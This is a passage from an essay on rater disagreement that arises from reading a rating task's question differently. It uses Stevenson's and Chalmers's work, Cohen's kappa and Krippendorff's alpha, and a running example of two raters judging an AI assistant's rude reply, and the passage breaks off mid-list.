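# Rater Disagreement That Comes from Reading the Task Differently

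## Ratings, raters and the two familiar sources of disagreement

Rater disagreement occurs when people give different answers to the same question about the same thing. Two examiners may give the same essay different grades, or one moderator may remove a comment that another would leave up. The usual explanations are that the raters disagree about the facts or hold different values. A third is that they understood the question differently, and each gave a sensible answer to the question as they understood it.

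### The parts of a rating task

In a rating task, a rater judges an item, such as a comment, an essay or an assistant's reply. The criterion is the property the rater looks for in the item, such as "harmful" or "well argued". The instructions contain the question the rater must answer, and they often come with guidelines, which are written rules for what the criterion covers and how to treat particular cases. Guidelines can run to dozens of pages, though some tasks have none. The response scale is the set of allowed answers, such as yes or no, a number from one to seven, or a choice between two replies. Raters also bring their own knowledge, tastes and habits of speech to the task.

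Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe an agreement study as a set of items, a set of categories and a set of coders who each assign one category to every item. This is enough to calculate agreement, but it leaves out the criterion and the instructions, the parts a rater has to interpret.

Many fields rely on ratings. Survey researchers ask people to rate their own health or the performance of a government. Examination boards need grades that do not depend on who marks the script. Online platforms employ moderators to enforce rules about abuse, and may train automatic filters on the moderators' decisions. AI developers use ratings to test and train their models. In preference tuning, raters compare a model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards the replies the raters prefer.

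*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional practice in language research, which is to collect several ratings for each item and reduce them to a single "gold" label, for instance by majority vote. This discards the record of who disagreed. A system that learns from the majority label also learns from how most of the raters interpreted the question.

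### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The names for the two familiar sources come from the American philosopher Charles L. Stevenson (1908–1979), best known for the view that moral language expresses and influences attitudes as well as describing things. His *Facts and Values* (1963) reprints a 1941 essay that opens by distinguishing two senses of "disagreement".

Two people disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that cannot both be true and neither is content to leave the other's belief unchallenged, as when doctors dispute the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other disfavours or favours less, and neither is content to let the other's attitude stand. Stevenson used "attitude" broadly, for any psychological disposition to be for or against a thing. Opposed attitudes cannot both be satisfied, as in his everyday example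 of two men who plan to dine together, one of whom wants to eat at a restaurant that the other dislikes.

He also warned that a dispute about attitudes can be a disagreement in belief, and the warning applies directly to rating tasks. If one man thinks most voters will favour a new tax and another thinks they will not, they disagree about what voters want, though their own feelings about the tax may be identical. Similarly, when two moderators have to decide whether most users would find a comment insulting and answer differently, they disagree about other people's reactions, though they may themselves find the comment equally distasteful.

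Stevenson thought that most arguments about values mix disagreement in attitude with disagreement in belief. In his main example, a union representative argues that a company's wages should be higher, and the company's representative replies that they should not. Their attitudes clash because one wants the increase and the other opposes it. They may also hold different beliefs about how far the cost of living has risen or whether the company could pay more and still make a profit.

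The attitudes dominate such an argument in two ways. First, they determine which beliefs are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union can accept the point but dismiss it as irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change what either side wants. Second, they determine when the argument ends. If the company comes to favor the higher wage, the union will stop arguing about living costs, even if the two sides still disagree about them.

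Beliefs influence attitudes in turn. A child who comes to believe that a live coal burns stops wanting to touch it, and agreement about the company's finances might likewise lead to agreement about wages. Stevenson denied that this must happen. In a 1937 essay he imagined two people, one naturally sympathetic and the other cold, who know every consequence of a public dole and still disagree about whether it would be good. He thought nobody could rule out such disagreement, and in the 1941 essay he declined to say how often it occurs. He considered the assumption that agreement on facts always leads to agreement on values useful for keeping an inquiry going, but thought there was no real evidence for it.

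Stevenson's definitions fit raters badly in one respect, because raters usually work alone and never learn what the others answered, so they have no chance to be discontented with one another's views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* distinguishes the activity of having a disagreement from the state of being in one. Two people who have never heard of each other can be in the state, and on the encyclopedia's interpretation, Stevenson accepted this but wrote mainly about the activity. The state is the sense that applies to ratings. Because raters never argue, there is less evidence of what kind of disagreement they are having. People who argue give reasons, and those reasons often show the kind.

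Stevenson also wrote that ethical terms are ambiguous and that opponents may use them in different senses, which sometimes leads to "artificial issues". He thought that it usually does not, because when one speaker says "good" with praise and the other says "bad" with condemnation, their attitudes plainly clash, whatever else they mean. That is a fair reply for conversation, but a tick in a box marked "harmful" expresses much less of the rater's praise or condemnation, and a rater may tick it with no strong feeling at all. Artificial issues may therefore be more common among ratings than among the disputes Stevenson had in mind.

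### One reply and three disagreements

For example, a user asks an AI assistant why a spreadsheet formula keeps returning an error. The assistant explains the mistake correctly and adds that only a fool would have left out the bracket. Two raters, Ruth and Daniel, separately answer the yes-or-no question "Is the reply harmful?" without any guidelines. Ruth ticks "yes" and Daniel ticks "no".

Suppose Ruth and Daniel both take the question to be whether the reply hurts the user badly enough to count against it, and would draw the line in the same place. Ruth believes a jibe like this leaves many beginners upset and unwilling to ask for help again, while Daniel believes nearly everyone laughs it off. They disagree in belief, and a good study of how users react to rude assistants could lead one of them to change their rating.

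Now suppose Ruth and Daniel understand the question in that same way and also agree about the reply's effect on the user, who winces, repairs the formula and forgets the remark within the hour. Ruth thinks nobody should have to accept even a small humiliation to get help, so she counts the wince against the reply. Daniel thinks a moment's discomfort is too slight to hold against a useful answer. This is disagreement in attitude. Like the pair who differ over the dole, they could know everything about the user and still disagree.

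In the last version, Ruth takes "harmful" to mean "offensive", and Daniel takes it to mean "likely to cause injury". Both see that the remark is rude, are confident that it will injure nobody, dislike it equally and wish the assistant had left it out. Each would give the other's rating if they read "harmful" the other's way. Their ratings differ because they read the task differently, so this is an interpretive disagreement. It fits neither of Stevenson's two categories, because the beliefs behind the two ratings can both be true and the raters' attitudes do not conflict.

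The ratings are the same in all three versions, one "yes" and one "no". The sources can also occur together. Ruth could read "harmful" as "offensive" and also care more about rudeness than Daniel does, just as the union and the company disagreed about both wages and the cost of living.

Careless slips also cause disagreement. Daniel might skim the reply and miss its last sentence, or mean to tick "yes" and hit the wrong box. He would correct himself if he saw the reply again, whereas a rater whose answer reflects a considered belief, a value or a reading of the task will normally stand by it. Khurana and colleagues call for methods that separate such noise from real differences of perspective. They count both lapses of attention and misinterpretations of the guidelines as annotator errors. That grouping suits a rater who has misread a clear rule, but not Ruth and Daniel, who made no mistake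 because no rule told them which sense of "harmful" to use.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually summarise ratings in a single figure for agreement rather than examine them pair by pair. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. Suppose Ruth and Daniel go on to label 100 replies, with the results below. The counts come from a worked example in Artstein and Poesio, in which two coders sorted utterances into statements and requests for information.

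| | Daniel: harmful | Daniel: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth: harmful** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Ruth: not harmful** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 replies, so percentage agreement is 70%. This figure is easy to understand but hard to compare across tasks, because raters who ignored the items would still agree some of the time, and how often depends on the task. Two people who choose at random between two equally likely labels will agree on half the items on average, and with three equally likely labels they will agree on a third.

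Lopsided data make the problem worse. If each rater gives one label to 95% of the items and the other label to 5%, they would agree by chance on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of the items. A team that reported 90% agreement on such data would have done slightly worse than chance. Moderation data can easily be this lopsided, since most comments break no rule.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. It is an agreement coefficient, a number that gives the agreement between raters after allowing for what chance would have produced. With Ao for the observed agreement and Ae for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is:

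κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the raters reached, and the denominator is the most they could have reached. Cohen estimated chance agreement from how often each rater used each label. Ruth calls 40% of the replies harmful and Daniel calls 30% harmful. If they had assigned labels at those rates without reading the replies, both would have said "harmful" for 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of them and "not harmful" for 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Expected agreement is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

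A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures for language researchers, James (2026) describes a common scale that labels kappa values from "poor" to "almost perfect", but adds that its cut-off points are not universally accepted and that some critics find any fixed threshold too rigid for subjective tasks.

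Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement between raters to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) describes an example in which two observers make a yes-or-no judgement on ten items. They agree on six, but after the correction for chance, alpha is only 0.095.

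Alpha is popular because it accepts any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can treat a near miss on a scale as less serious than a wide one. Krippendorff shows the effect of this last feature with four observers, twelve items and some missing values. If the analyst counts every mismatch equally, alpha is 0.743. If the analyst treats the same values as ranks, so that a 2 against a 3 matters less than a 1 against a 4, alpha rises to 0.815.

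None of these figures reveals the cause of a disagreement. Kappa for Ruth and Daniel is calculated only from the four counts in the table, and very different causes can produce the same counts. Suppose that Ruth always reads "harmful" as "offensive" and Daniel always reads it as "likely to cause injury". Then 20 of the replies are both rude and dangerous, and 50 are neither. Another 20 are rude but not dangerous, like the remark about the bracket, and only Ruth marks them as harmful. The remaining 10 are polite but dangerous, such as a courteous recommendation to take far too much of a medicine, and only Daniel marks those. Kappa is 0.35, even though each rater has answered every question correctly as he or she understood it.

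The table would look the same if both raters read the task the same way but differed over the facts, with Ruth expecting more distress from insults and Daniel expecting more accidents from bad advice. It would also look the same if they agreed about every consequence but cared about different ones, or if inattention had produced 30 wrong ratings in the same pattern. Kappa's correction for chance does not distinguish these cases, because it treats Ruth's more frequent use of "harmful" as a personal tendency, whether it comes from a broader reading of the task, a gloomier view of users or a stronger dislike of rudeness.

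Methodologists accept that a low agreement figure needs a diagnosis. According to James, low agreement can indicate under-specified instructions, insufficient training or subjectivity in the task. Artstein and Poesio write that if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the annotation scheme does not suit the data. When Ruth and Daniel read the task differently, the scheme is at fault because it never specified what "harmful" meant.

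High agreement can also mislead. Artstein and Poesio hold that when coders produce consistently similar results, researchers can infer that the coders share an understanding of the guidelines. They also warn that good agreement does not guarantee a correct result, since two observers may have the same prejudice. The inference to a shared understanding can itself be wrong, because it depends on which items the raters happened to see. Ruth and Daniel gave matching labels to 70 replies even though they were answering different questions about each one. If the batch had contained only those 70 replies, their kappa would have been a perfect 1.

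## When raters answer different questions

An exact definition of interpretive disagreement has to include the question each rater had in mind, which agreement coefficients leave out.

### A definition

A rating depends on how the rater reads the question and how they would answer it under that reading. Here q₁ is the question "Is the reply offensive?" and q₂ is "Is the reply likely to cause injury?". R(q₁) and D(q₁) are the answers Ruth and Daniel would give to q₁ about one particular reply if they considered it carefully. This condition excludes slips of attention.

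Ruth, who reads "harmful" as "offensive", submits R(q₁), and Daniel, who reads it as "likely to cause injury", submits D(q₂). Their disagreement is purely interpretive if their ratings differ although they would give the same answer to each reading:

R(q₁) ≠ D(q₂), but R(q₁) = D(q₁) and R(q₂) = D(q₂)

The reply about the missing bracket fits this definition, as the table below shows. The bold answers are the two that reach the researcher.

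| | q₁: offensive? | q₂: likely to cause injury? |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | **yes** | no |
| **Daniel** | yes | **no** |

Ruth and Daniel agree in each column. Their ratings differ only because one rater's bold answer comes from the first column and the other's comes from the second. In the two earlier versions of the example, where they differed in belief or in attitude, they had the same question in mind but answered it differently.

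The answers that are not in bold are hypothetical, since Daniel may never have asked himself whether the remark was offensive. *Words Matter* (Vermeulen, 2013), a doctoral thesis on the role of words in philosophical debate, gives a similar example from ordinary conversation. Muriel, a German speaker, tells her American friend Hanna that John has bought a "beamer", which in German is a video projector. Hanna thinks she means a BMW and denies that he bought one. Hanna may have no opinion about whether John owns a projector, but Vermeulen still counts the dispute as wholly verbal, because neither woman believes anything that conflicts with what the other meant. The definition for raters is stricter, since it requires matching answers. It is also easy to apply, because Daniel has the reply in front of him and can answer the other question when asked.

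Roughly, two raters share a reading of a label if they would accept the same findings as settling whether it applies, even if they expect different findings. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both read "harmful" as "likely to cause injury" but disagree about whether a certain dose of a medicine is dangerous. They will label some replies differently even though they share a reading. A reading therefore can't be just a list of the items to which a rater would apply the label, because then every disagreement would be interpretive. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the same point in *Verbal Disputes* about people who disagree over whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer but can still mean the same thing by "murderer".

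Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, says it is notoriously difficult to distinguish people who use a word differently from people who have slightly different beliefs about the subject, and even harder when the word's meaning is indeterminate. "Harmful" and "biased" both have indeterminate meanings.

### Mixed and hidden cases

A case is mixed if the raters read the task differently, give different ratings, and would still disagree under at least one of the two readings if both adopted it. Chalmers calls the corresponding disputes "partly verbal". If Ruth ticks "yes" and Daniel ticks "no", there are four possibilities, depending on how each would answer the other's question.

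| Ruth on injury | Daniel on offence | Ratings if both ask about offence | Ratings if both ask about injury | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | both "yes" | both "no" | purely interpretive |
| no | no | still differ | both "no" | mixed |
| yes | yes | both "yes" | still differ | mixed |
| yes | no | still differ | still differ | mixed |

Suppose Daniel thinks "only a fool would have left out the bracket" is friendly banter and not offensive, as in the second row. If the designer tells both raters to look for injury, their ratings will match, and the wording will wrongly seem to have been the whole problem. They will still disagree if told to look for offence, and the wording will then wrongly seem to have had nothing to do with it.

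In the last row, the raters read the task differently, but they would still disagree if they shared a reading. Imagine a reply that jeers at a man for being afraid of ladders and tells him to stand his ladder on wet grass. Ruth finds the jeer offensive and expects him to fall, while Daniel thinks the joke is harmless and the ladder is safe. A St Andrews thesis, *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, distinguishes talking past each other from not really disagreeing, both of which are called "verbal disputes". Ruth and Daniel are talking past each other about the ladder, but they also really disagree.

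Two raters can give the same rating and still disagree. Suppose an assistant tells a joke that mocks a religious ceremony. Ruth takes "harmful" to mean objectionable. She enjoys irreverence and sees nothing to object to, so she ticks "not harmful". Daniel thinks nobody should mock what other people hold sacred, but he takes "harmful" to mean causing injury. He finds no injury, so he also ticks "not harmful". Their ratings would have differed if Daniel had read the question as Ruth did, or if Ruth had kept her reading but shared Daniel's attitude.

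Sometimes two raters give the same answer only because they read the question differently. Suppose an assistant teases a dieter about his willpower and recommends a two-day fast. Ruth finds the teasing offensive but believes the fast is safe, while Daniel doesn't mind the teasing but believes the fast will make people faint. Both tick "harmful", Ruth because she takes it to mean offensive and Daniel because he takes it to mean dangerous. Once the designer settles on one meaning, one of them will switch to "not harmful" and measured agreement will fall, although neither has changed their mind about the reply.

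Chalmers mentions the same problem in conversation, calling it merely verbal agreement, where people appear to agree only because they understand a key word differently. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, defines his terms so that people can talk past one another when they agree as well as when they disagree. In conversation, a further remark may reveal the misunderstanding. Raters who work alone have no such exchange, and researchers rarely investigate matching labels.

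### Chalmers on verbal disputes

Chalmers begins with a story from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks quickly around the tree. The squirrel moves too, keeping the trunk between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James replied that it depends on what "going round" means. The man does go round the squirrel if it means passing to the north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being first in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. James thought the parties would have nothing left to argue about once they had made this distinction.

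By one common definition, a dispute is verbal when the parties use a sentence to express two different claims and agree about the truth of both. This is close to the definition of a purely interpretive disagreement given above, but Chalmers considers it too narrow. Suppose both parties mean by "go round" whatever English speakers in general mean by it, and that this is just one thing. Then one party is denying the same claim the other is making, and one of them is wrong about English. Their quarrel is as pointless as before, and they can end it in the same way. In his lecture slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, he gives the example of a person who says "I am flying" and is told that she is not, because she isn't propelling herself through the air. The dispute is verbal even though one of the two is mistaken about the word.

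His broader definition covers these cases. Under it, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in the sentence and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. The definition for raters also covers them, because it refers to the question each rater was answering, even if it was the wrong one. If the guidelines define "harmful" as "likely to cause injury" and Ruth overlooked the definition, her reading is wrong, but her disagreement with Daniel about the bracket is still interpretive.

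Chalmers adds that whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal or substantive depends on who is disputing it and what else they agree on. People who agree that the man is circling some animal, but disagree about whether it is a squirrel or a mouse, have a factual dispute over the same words. A designer therefore cannot assume that all disagreement over the question "Is the reply harmful?" is interpretive. Ruth and Daniel may disagree about what the question means, while two of their colleagues read it the same way and disagree about the facts.

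### Elimination as a set of questions for raters

Asking people what they mean by a word is an unreliable way to find out whether they mean the same thing. Chalmers points out that people often cannot explain well what their own words mean, and Cohnitz adds that they can explain a word differently and still use it the same way. One person might say that "bachelor" means any man and another that it means any unmarried person, but after working through some examples, both might realise they had meant "unmarried man" all along. Likewise, two raters who write different definitions of "harmful" may understand it the same way.

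Chalmers therefore proposes a "method of elimination" that requires no definitions. It is meant for people in conversation, but a task designer can use it with raters who never meet by relaying messages between them.

The designer first bans the disputed word and close synonyms such as "damaging", then asks each rater, "Without using the word 'harmful', what about this reply decided your answer?" The slides also rule out mentioning the word, so Ruth could not write that "harmful" covers insults. The designer wants a remark about the reply, not about English. Ruth writes that the last sentence insults the user, and Daniel writes that nobody could get hurt by following the advice.

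The second step is to look for a sentence that uses only the remaining words and that the parties still disagree about. The designer turns each reason into a question and asks both raters, "Does the last sentence insult the user?" and "Could anyone get hurt by following the advice?" Ruth and Daniel both answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

Any disagreement that turns up has to be part of the original one. Chalmers's test is roughly that if the parties came to agree that the new sentence was true, they would agree that the old one was true, and likewise for false. A designer could ask raters, "If you changed your mind about this, would you change your rating?" Ruth and Daniel may disagree about whether the explanation of the formula is elegant, but this would not affect either rating.

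Some disagreements pass this test for the wrong reason. Astronomers who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether to define astronomical terms in the way most useful to science. Resolving that second disagreement would settle the argument about Pluto, but only by deciding how to use the word "planet", so Chalmers excludes it. Similarly, Ruth and Daniel might disagree about whether the company that commissioned the ratings worries more about complaints or about lawsuits. The designer can catch such cases with a follow-up question: "Would that change your view of the reply, or your view of what we are asking?"

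The third step is to interpret the result. If a relevant disagreement remains, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the raters can turn to what is left of it. In the version of the example where Ruth and Daniel differed in belief, they would still disagree about whether a jibe like this leaves many beginners unwilling to ask for help again. If it is unclear whether the raters understand the new question in the same way, the designer repeats the procedure and bans another word, perhaps "insult". If no disagreement remains, the original dispute was verbal, with one exception.

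The exception arises when the parties have no words left to state their disagreement. Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, disagree about which acts are right. They can restate the dispute with "ought" if "right" is banned, but if every moral word is banned, they may be unable to state any disagreement, although intuitively they still have one. Chalmers calls a dispute "bedrock" when the parties cannot restate it in more basic terms. Ruth and Daniel come close to a bedrock dispute in the version where they know everything about the user and differ only in attitude. A designer who banned "should", "bad" and "acceptable" along with "harmful" would find no remaining disagreement and would wrongly conclude that Ruth and Daniel had read the task differently. The designer has to leave them enough evaluative words to answer a question such as "Should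 a moment's discomfort count against a useful reply?"

Chalmers has a shortcut for disputes about what something is, which he calls the "subscript gambit". One philosopher might say that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They can stop using the word "freedom" and call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. If they then agree that freedom₂ would be really valuable, that freedom₁ is somewhat valuable, and that freedom₁ brings a weaker kind of moral responsibility, they were arguing about a word. If they disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, they have found a better question to argue about.

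For raters, the designer can replace the single box with two, one for harmful₁, which means that the reply is offensive, and one for harmful₂, which means that it is likely to cause injury. Each rater fills in both boxes, which supplies the two answers missing from the first table. The two boxes also reveal differences hidden by matching ratings. A designer who used elimination only on conflicting ratings would never examine the reply to the dieter, which both raters marked as harmful. With two boxes, Ruth's "yes" and "no" would appear beside Daniel's "no" and "yes". The designer does need to know the likely readings in advance, but the reasons collected in the first step of elimination should suggest them.

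Chalmers warns that elimination is a heuristic, not a definition of a verbal dispute or a mechanical procedure, because it has exceptions and its users must already be able to recognise the clear cases. It sometimes turns up a factual disagreement alongside a wholly verbal one, for instance when agreement on the fact would happen to change one party's mind about the disputed sentence. He thinks this does little harm, since the parties still end up discussing something real. It would matter more to a researcher counting how many disagreements came from each source.

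### Objections to the method

Vermeulen finds several faults in elimination, most of which can be repaired. She thinks Chalmers's test for whether one disagreement is part of another is too strict, because people can have more than one reason for a verdict. Two raters who read "harmful" in the same broad way might disagree about a reply because of both its tone and its medical advice. If they came to agree that the tone was fine, they would still disagree about the reply because of the advice, yet their dispute about tone was part of the original one. She would drop the requirement that resolving the smaller disagreement must settle the larger one. For raters, it is enough to ask whether a change of mind could affect the rating.

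Her next criticism concerns people who are wrong about a word. Suppose Hanna learns that Muriel meant a projector by "beamer", and denies that John bought a projector either. Even if the two later agreed that he had bought one, they should not agree that he had bought a "beamer", since in English that is a BMW. The test therefore fails to connect the dispute about the projector to the dispute about the "beamer". Vermeulen suspects that the solution is to consider what the speaker meant by the sentence, but is not sure how this would work. Ratings avoid the difficulty because the definition already treats a rating as an answer to the question the rater had in mind, whether or not it also correctly answers the official question.

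Vermeulen mainly objects that elimination does too little, even when repaired. Two philosophers disagree about whether the victims of terrorism are always non-combatants, because one uses "terrorism" for political violence against non-combatants and the other uses it for political violence intended to spread fear through a wider community. They can stop using the word and discover that they agree, but everyone else will go on using it, and it will be no clearer what the wider debate is about. She calls such disputes "vital" and thinks the way to resolve them is to decide what the word ought to mean, given the purpose of the debate.

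The objection holds for rating tasks, since even if a designer establishes that Ruth and Daniel read "harmful" differently, raters will still see the same word on the next thousand replies. This limits what elimination can achieve but doesn't count against using it to diagnose disagreements. Chalmers also accepts that a word's meaning can matter, as with "torture" or the terms of a contract, and that there are real questions about what words ought to mean. In a rating project, unlike in the public debate about terrorism, somebody in charge can choose a meaning and write it down.

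Cohnitz doubts that the method always gives the right diagnosis. He takes an example from Chalmers's earlier work in which humans and Martians look at a table with two apples on it. The humans count two objects, and the Martians count three because they regard the pair as a further object. They could agree to speak of two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But the humans might still insist that there are really no m-objects, because the two species have different basic concepts of existence and neither can acquire the other's. Elimination would classify this as a substantive dispute. Cohnitz thinks they are still talking past each other. He calls this a "deep conceptual disagreement", unlike a shallow one, which disappears once the parties distinguish the meanings. He objects that Chalmers's exception for bedrock disputes exempts philosophers too readily, because philosophy is full of fundamental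 terms.

Most raters are in a better position than the Martians. Daniel can learn what Ruth means by "harmful" from a sentence of explanation and a few examples, and then answer her question. If a rater still could not grasp a colleague's reading, one cell of the table would be empty, and it would be most honest to leave the pair unclassified. The complaint about bedrock is harder to dismiss, because many rating criteria are moral or close to it. When two raters agree on every fact but differ over whether a small humiliation should count, they may have opposed attitudes, or they may understand "should" differently. The designer can repeat the procedure and ask whether they mean "morally should" or "should if the company wants to keep its customers". Once there are no more such meanings to test, the designer cannot use elimination to tell a difference in attitude from a difference in the most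 basic concepts.

### Whether a misreading is a disagreement in belief

It is possible to accept everything so far and still deny that interpretive disagreement is a third source. On this view, a rater who misreads the task has a false belief about what the requester, the person or company that commissioned the ratings, wants to know. The argument runs as follows:

1. A rater who answers a question believes that the requester wants an answer to that question.
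2. If two raters have different readings, their beliefs about what the requester wants cannot both be true.
3. People whose beliefs cannot both be true disagree in belief.
4. Interpretive disagreement is therefore a kind of disagreement in belief.

Stevenson's work gives the argument some support, because he counted a dispute about what voters favour as a disagreement in belief, and what the requester wants is also someone else's attitude. Chalmers's definition also seems to help, since it traces every verbal dispute to a disagreement about meaning, and he says it works best if speakers have beliefs, perhaps unspoken, about what their words mean.

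The first premise is stronger than it needs to be. Vermeulen and Cohnitz both doubt that using a word requires any belief about its meaning. Cohnitz cites evidence that children learn to use words before they can make judgements about words, so young children may speak competently without the concepts such beliefs require. Adult raters have those concepts, but a person labelling several hundred replies in an afternoon may see the word "harmful", look for insults and move on, without forming any view about the requester. Vermeulen explains verbal disputes by what each speaker means to convey, and we can similarly identify a rater's reading from the question they set out to answer.

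The second premise fails in some of the cases that matter most. Knoll, developing an account by the philosopher Ted Sider, discusses the question "Is the pope a bachelor?" If "bachelor" means an unmarried man, the answer is yes. If it means an unmarried man who is eligible for marriage, the answer is no. If both meanings fit English usage equally well, people who give different answers may each be right on a good understanding of the question. Similarly, a requester who wrote "Is the reply harmful?" without guidelines may never have considered whether rudeness counts. In that case, there is no fact about which of the two questions the requester wanted answered, and Ruth and Daniel can each regard their own reading as reasonable without contradicting each other or making a mistake. But if each believed that the requester wanted exactly one thing, and they named different things, their beliefs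 would conflict even if both were false.

Many raters do have such beliefs, especially when they are trying to follow written guidelines. In those cases the raters do disagree in belief, as the objection holds, but about the question, not the item. In the notation above, this disagreement explains why Ruth's rating is R(q₁) when Daniel's is D(q₂). It doesn't affect whether R(q₁) equals D(q₁), which depends on what the two of them think about the reply. The same belief can affect either how raters read the question or how they answer it. If the question is "Would the company want to publish this reply?", raters who differ over the company's wishes read the question the same way and disagree about the answer. If the question is whether the reply is harmful, the same difference may lead them to read the question differently.

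The two kinds of disagreement also have different remedies. A good study of how users react to insults could change Ruth's or Daniel's answer to the question each has in mind, but it would not tell them which question to answer. The requester can settle that in one sentence. Even a requester who had no settled view before can simply choose a question, but no choice by the requester can make a dangerous dose safe. Chalmers draws a similar contrast. If a prize depended on whether the man goes round the squirrel, the parties could settle who had won by settling how people use the words. Agreeing about words would not help if the path of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on the exact position of a particle.

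Someone could still call both of these "disagreement in belief", and the subscript gambit applies to that dispute too. Let belief₁ include any belief a rater has, and let belief₂ include only beliefs that bear on the answer to the question as the rater reads it. Many interpretive disagreements are then disagreements in belief₁, but no purely interpretive disagreement is a disagreement in belief₂. If both sides accept this, they differ only over the label, and the narrower sense is more useful to a designer who has to choose between gathering more evidence about the items and rewriting the question. One could also object that choosing a reading can itself express a value. That objection is about more than labels, and it is strongest when the criterion is moral.

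## What in a task can be read in more than one way

Ruth and Daniel gave different ratings because one word in the question had two meanings. Raters can also read a task differently when a word has no clear boundary, when the guidelines have no rule for the case, or when one of them misreads a clear instruction. These problems need different fixes, so the task's designer needs to know which one occurred.

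### Ambiguity, vagueness, underspecification and misreading

Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. The word "harmful" is ambiguous, and so are some sentences in which every word is clear. If the guidelines tell raters to "flag insults and threats against public officials", one rater may flag every insult and another only the insults aimed at officials, because the grammar allows both readings. The designer can remove the ambiguity by choosing one meaning and rewriting the sentence.

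Wording is vague when it has one meaning but no sharp boundary. If raters have to flag "long" replies, they will agree about replies of 20 words and 2,000 words, but they may disagree about one of 300. The designer has to set a cutoff, perhaps at 250 words, or give examples close to where the cutoff should be.

Even specialists find it hard to tell ambiguity from vagueness. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe studied a task in which raters decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence is "Then he sobered" and the second is "He was drunk". Whether the second follows depends on "sobered", because people can sober up from alcohol or from other drugs. The word might be ambiguous, with two meanings, or vague, with one meaning that leaves the substance unstated.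 They found this distinction so unclear that they put both kinds of case into one category.

Guidelines are underspecified when they don't cover a kind of case that raters meet. Khurana and colleagues give the example of a text that begins "Berlin decided", where raters have to label "Berlin" as a location or an organisation. All the raters can see that the city's name stands for a government, and they all understand both labels. But without a rule for such names, one rater may go by what "Berlin" usually refers to and another by what it refers to here. The designer needs to add a rule, and defining "location" more carefully might not help.

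Khurana and colleagues call this "task ambiguity". Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, also use "ambiguity" for any instructions that give raters too little information to decide the label, whether the cause is an ambiguous word, a vague word or a missing rule.

Misreading occurs when the text is clear and a rater gets it wrong. The guidelines might tell raters to tick a box if a reply contains no factual errors, and a hurried rater might tick it for replies that do. Harvey and colleagues count every failure to follow the instructions as an "error". The people they interviewed, who had worked on annotation projects, mostly described such errors as honest mistakes. They blamed fatigue and shortcuts, such as judging the sentiment of a text from a few keywords.

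A misreading affects every item of the same kind, unlike a careless slip, and the rater will notice it only when they see the guidelines again. The natural remedy is feedback or more training. But if many raters misread the same sentence, it is probably harder to understand than its author realised.

### Telling these apart from item ambiguity

Sometimes the task is clear but the item is ambiguous. Khurana and colleagues mention the comment "Wow, they are such a great community", which could be sincere or sarcastic. Two raters who share a precise definition of hate speech might still label it differently. Harvey and colleagues call this "impossibility", because the data do not contain enough information to determine the label.

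A designer can usually tell the difference by asking what information would settle the rating. Earlier messages in the conversation would probably show whether the comment about the community was sarcastic, but a definition of hate speech would not. For "Berlin decided", raters need clearer label definitions, because reading the rest of the newspaper would not tell them which label the designer wanted.

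A vague word can make raters disagree whether it appears in the item or in the task's guidelines. In one of Jiang and de Marneffe's items, a speaker complains that somewhere, possibly a stadium, isn't large enough, and says that about 40,000 people squeezed in. Raters had to decide whether it follows that "it doesn't hold many people". Three of the five original raters said it follows, and two said the sentences contradict each other. Here the vague word, "many", is in the item. It would be in the task if the guidelines asked raters to flag replies with "many mistakes".

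Raters may agree after the guidelines change even if the guidelines did not cause their original disagreement. If a designer added the rule "treat possible sarcasm as sincere", ratings of the comment about the community would match, although nobody would have learned what its writer meant. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, conclude that there is no established method for separating disagreements due to ambiguous sentences from those due to gaps in the guidelines or the annotators' behaviour.

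### Where the main taxonomies put task wording

In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty proposed an influential classification called the "Triangle of Reference". As Jiang and de Marneffe describe it, the triangle's three corners are the sentence, the labels as the guidelines define them, and the annotators. Too little information at any corner can produce disagreement, so the classification treats task wording as a separate source of disagreement.

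Interpretive disagreement only partly fits that corner, however, because it requires both a task that can be read in two ways, or at least misread, and raters who read it differently. In Jayaweera and Dorr's description, the annotators' corner includes differences in how people understand the task. A researcher could therefore attribute the disagreement between Ruth and Daniel to the guidelines or to the habits of speech that each brought to the word "harmful".

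Jiang and de Marneffe divide the three corners into ten more specific causes. Three of these come from underspecified guidelines:

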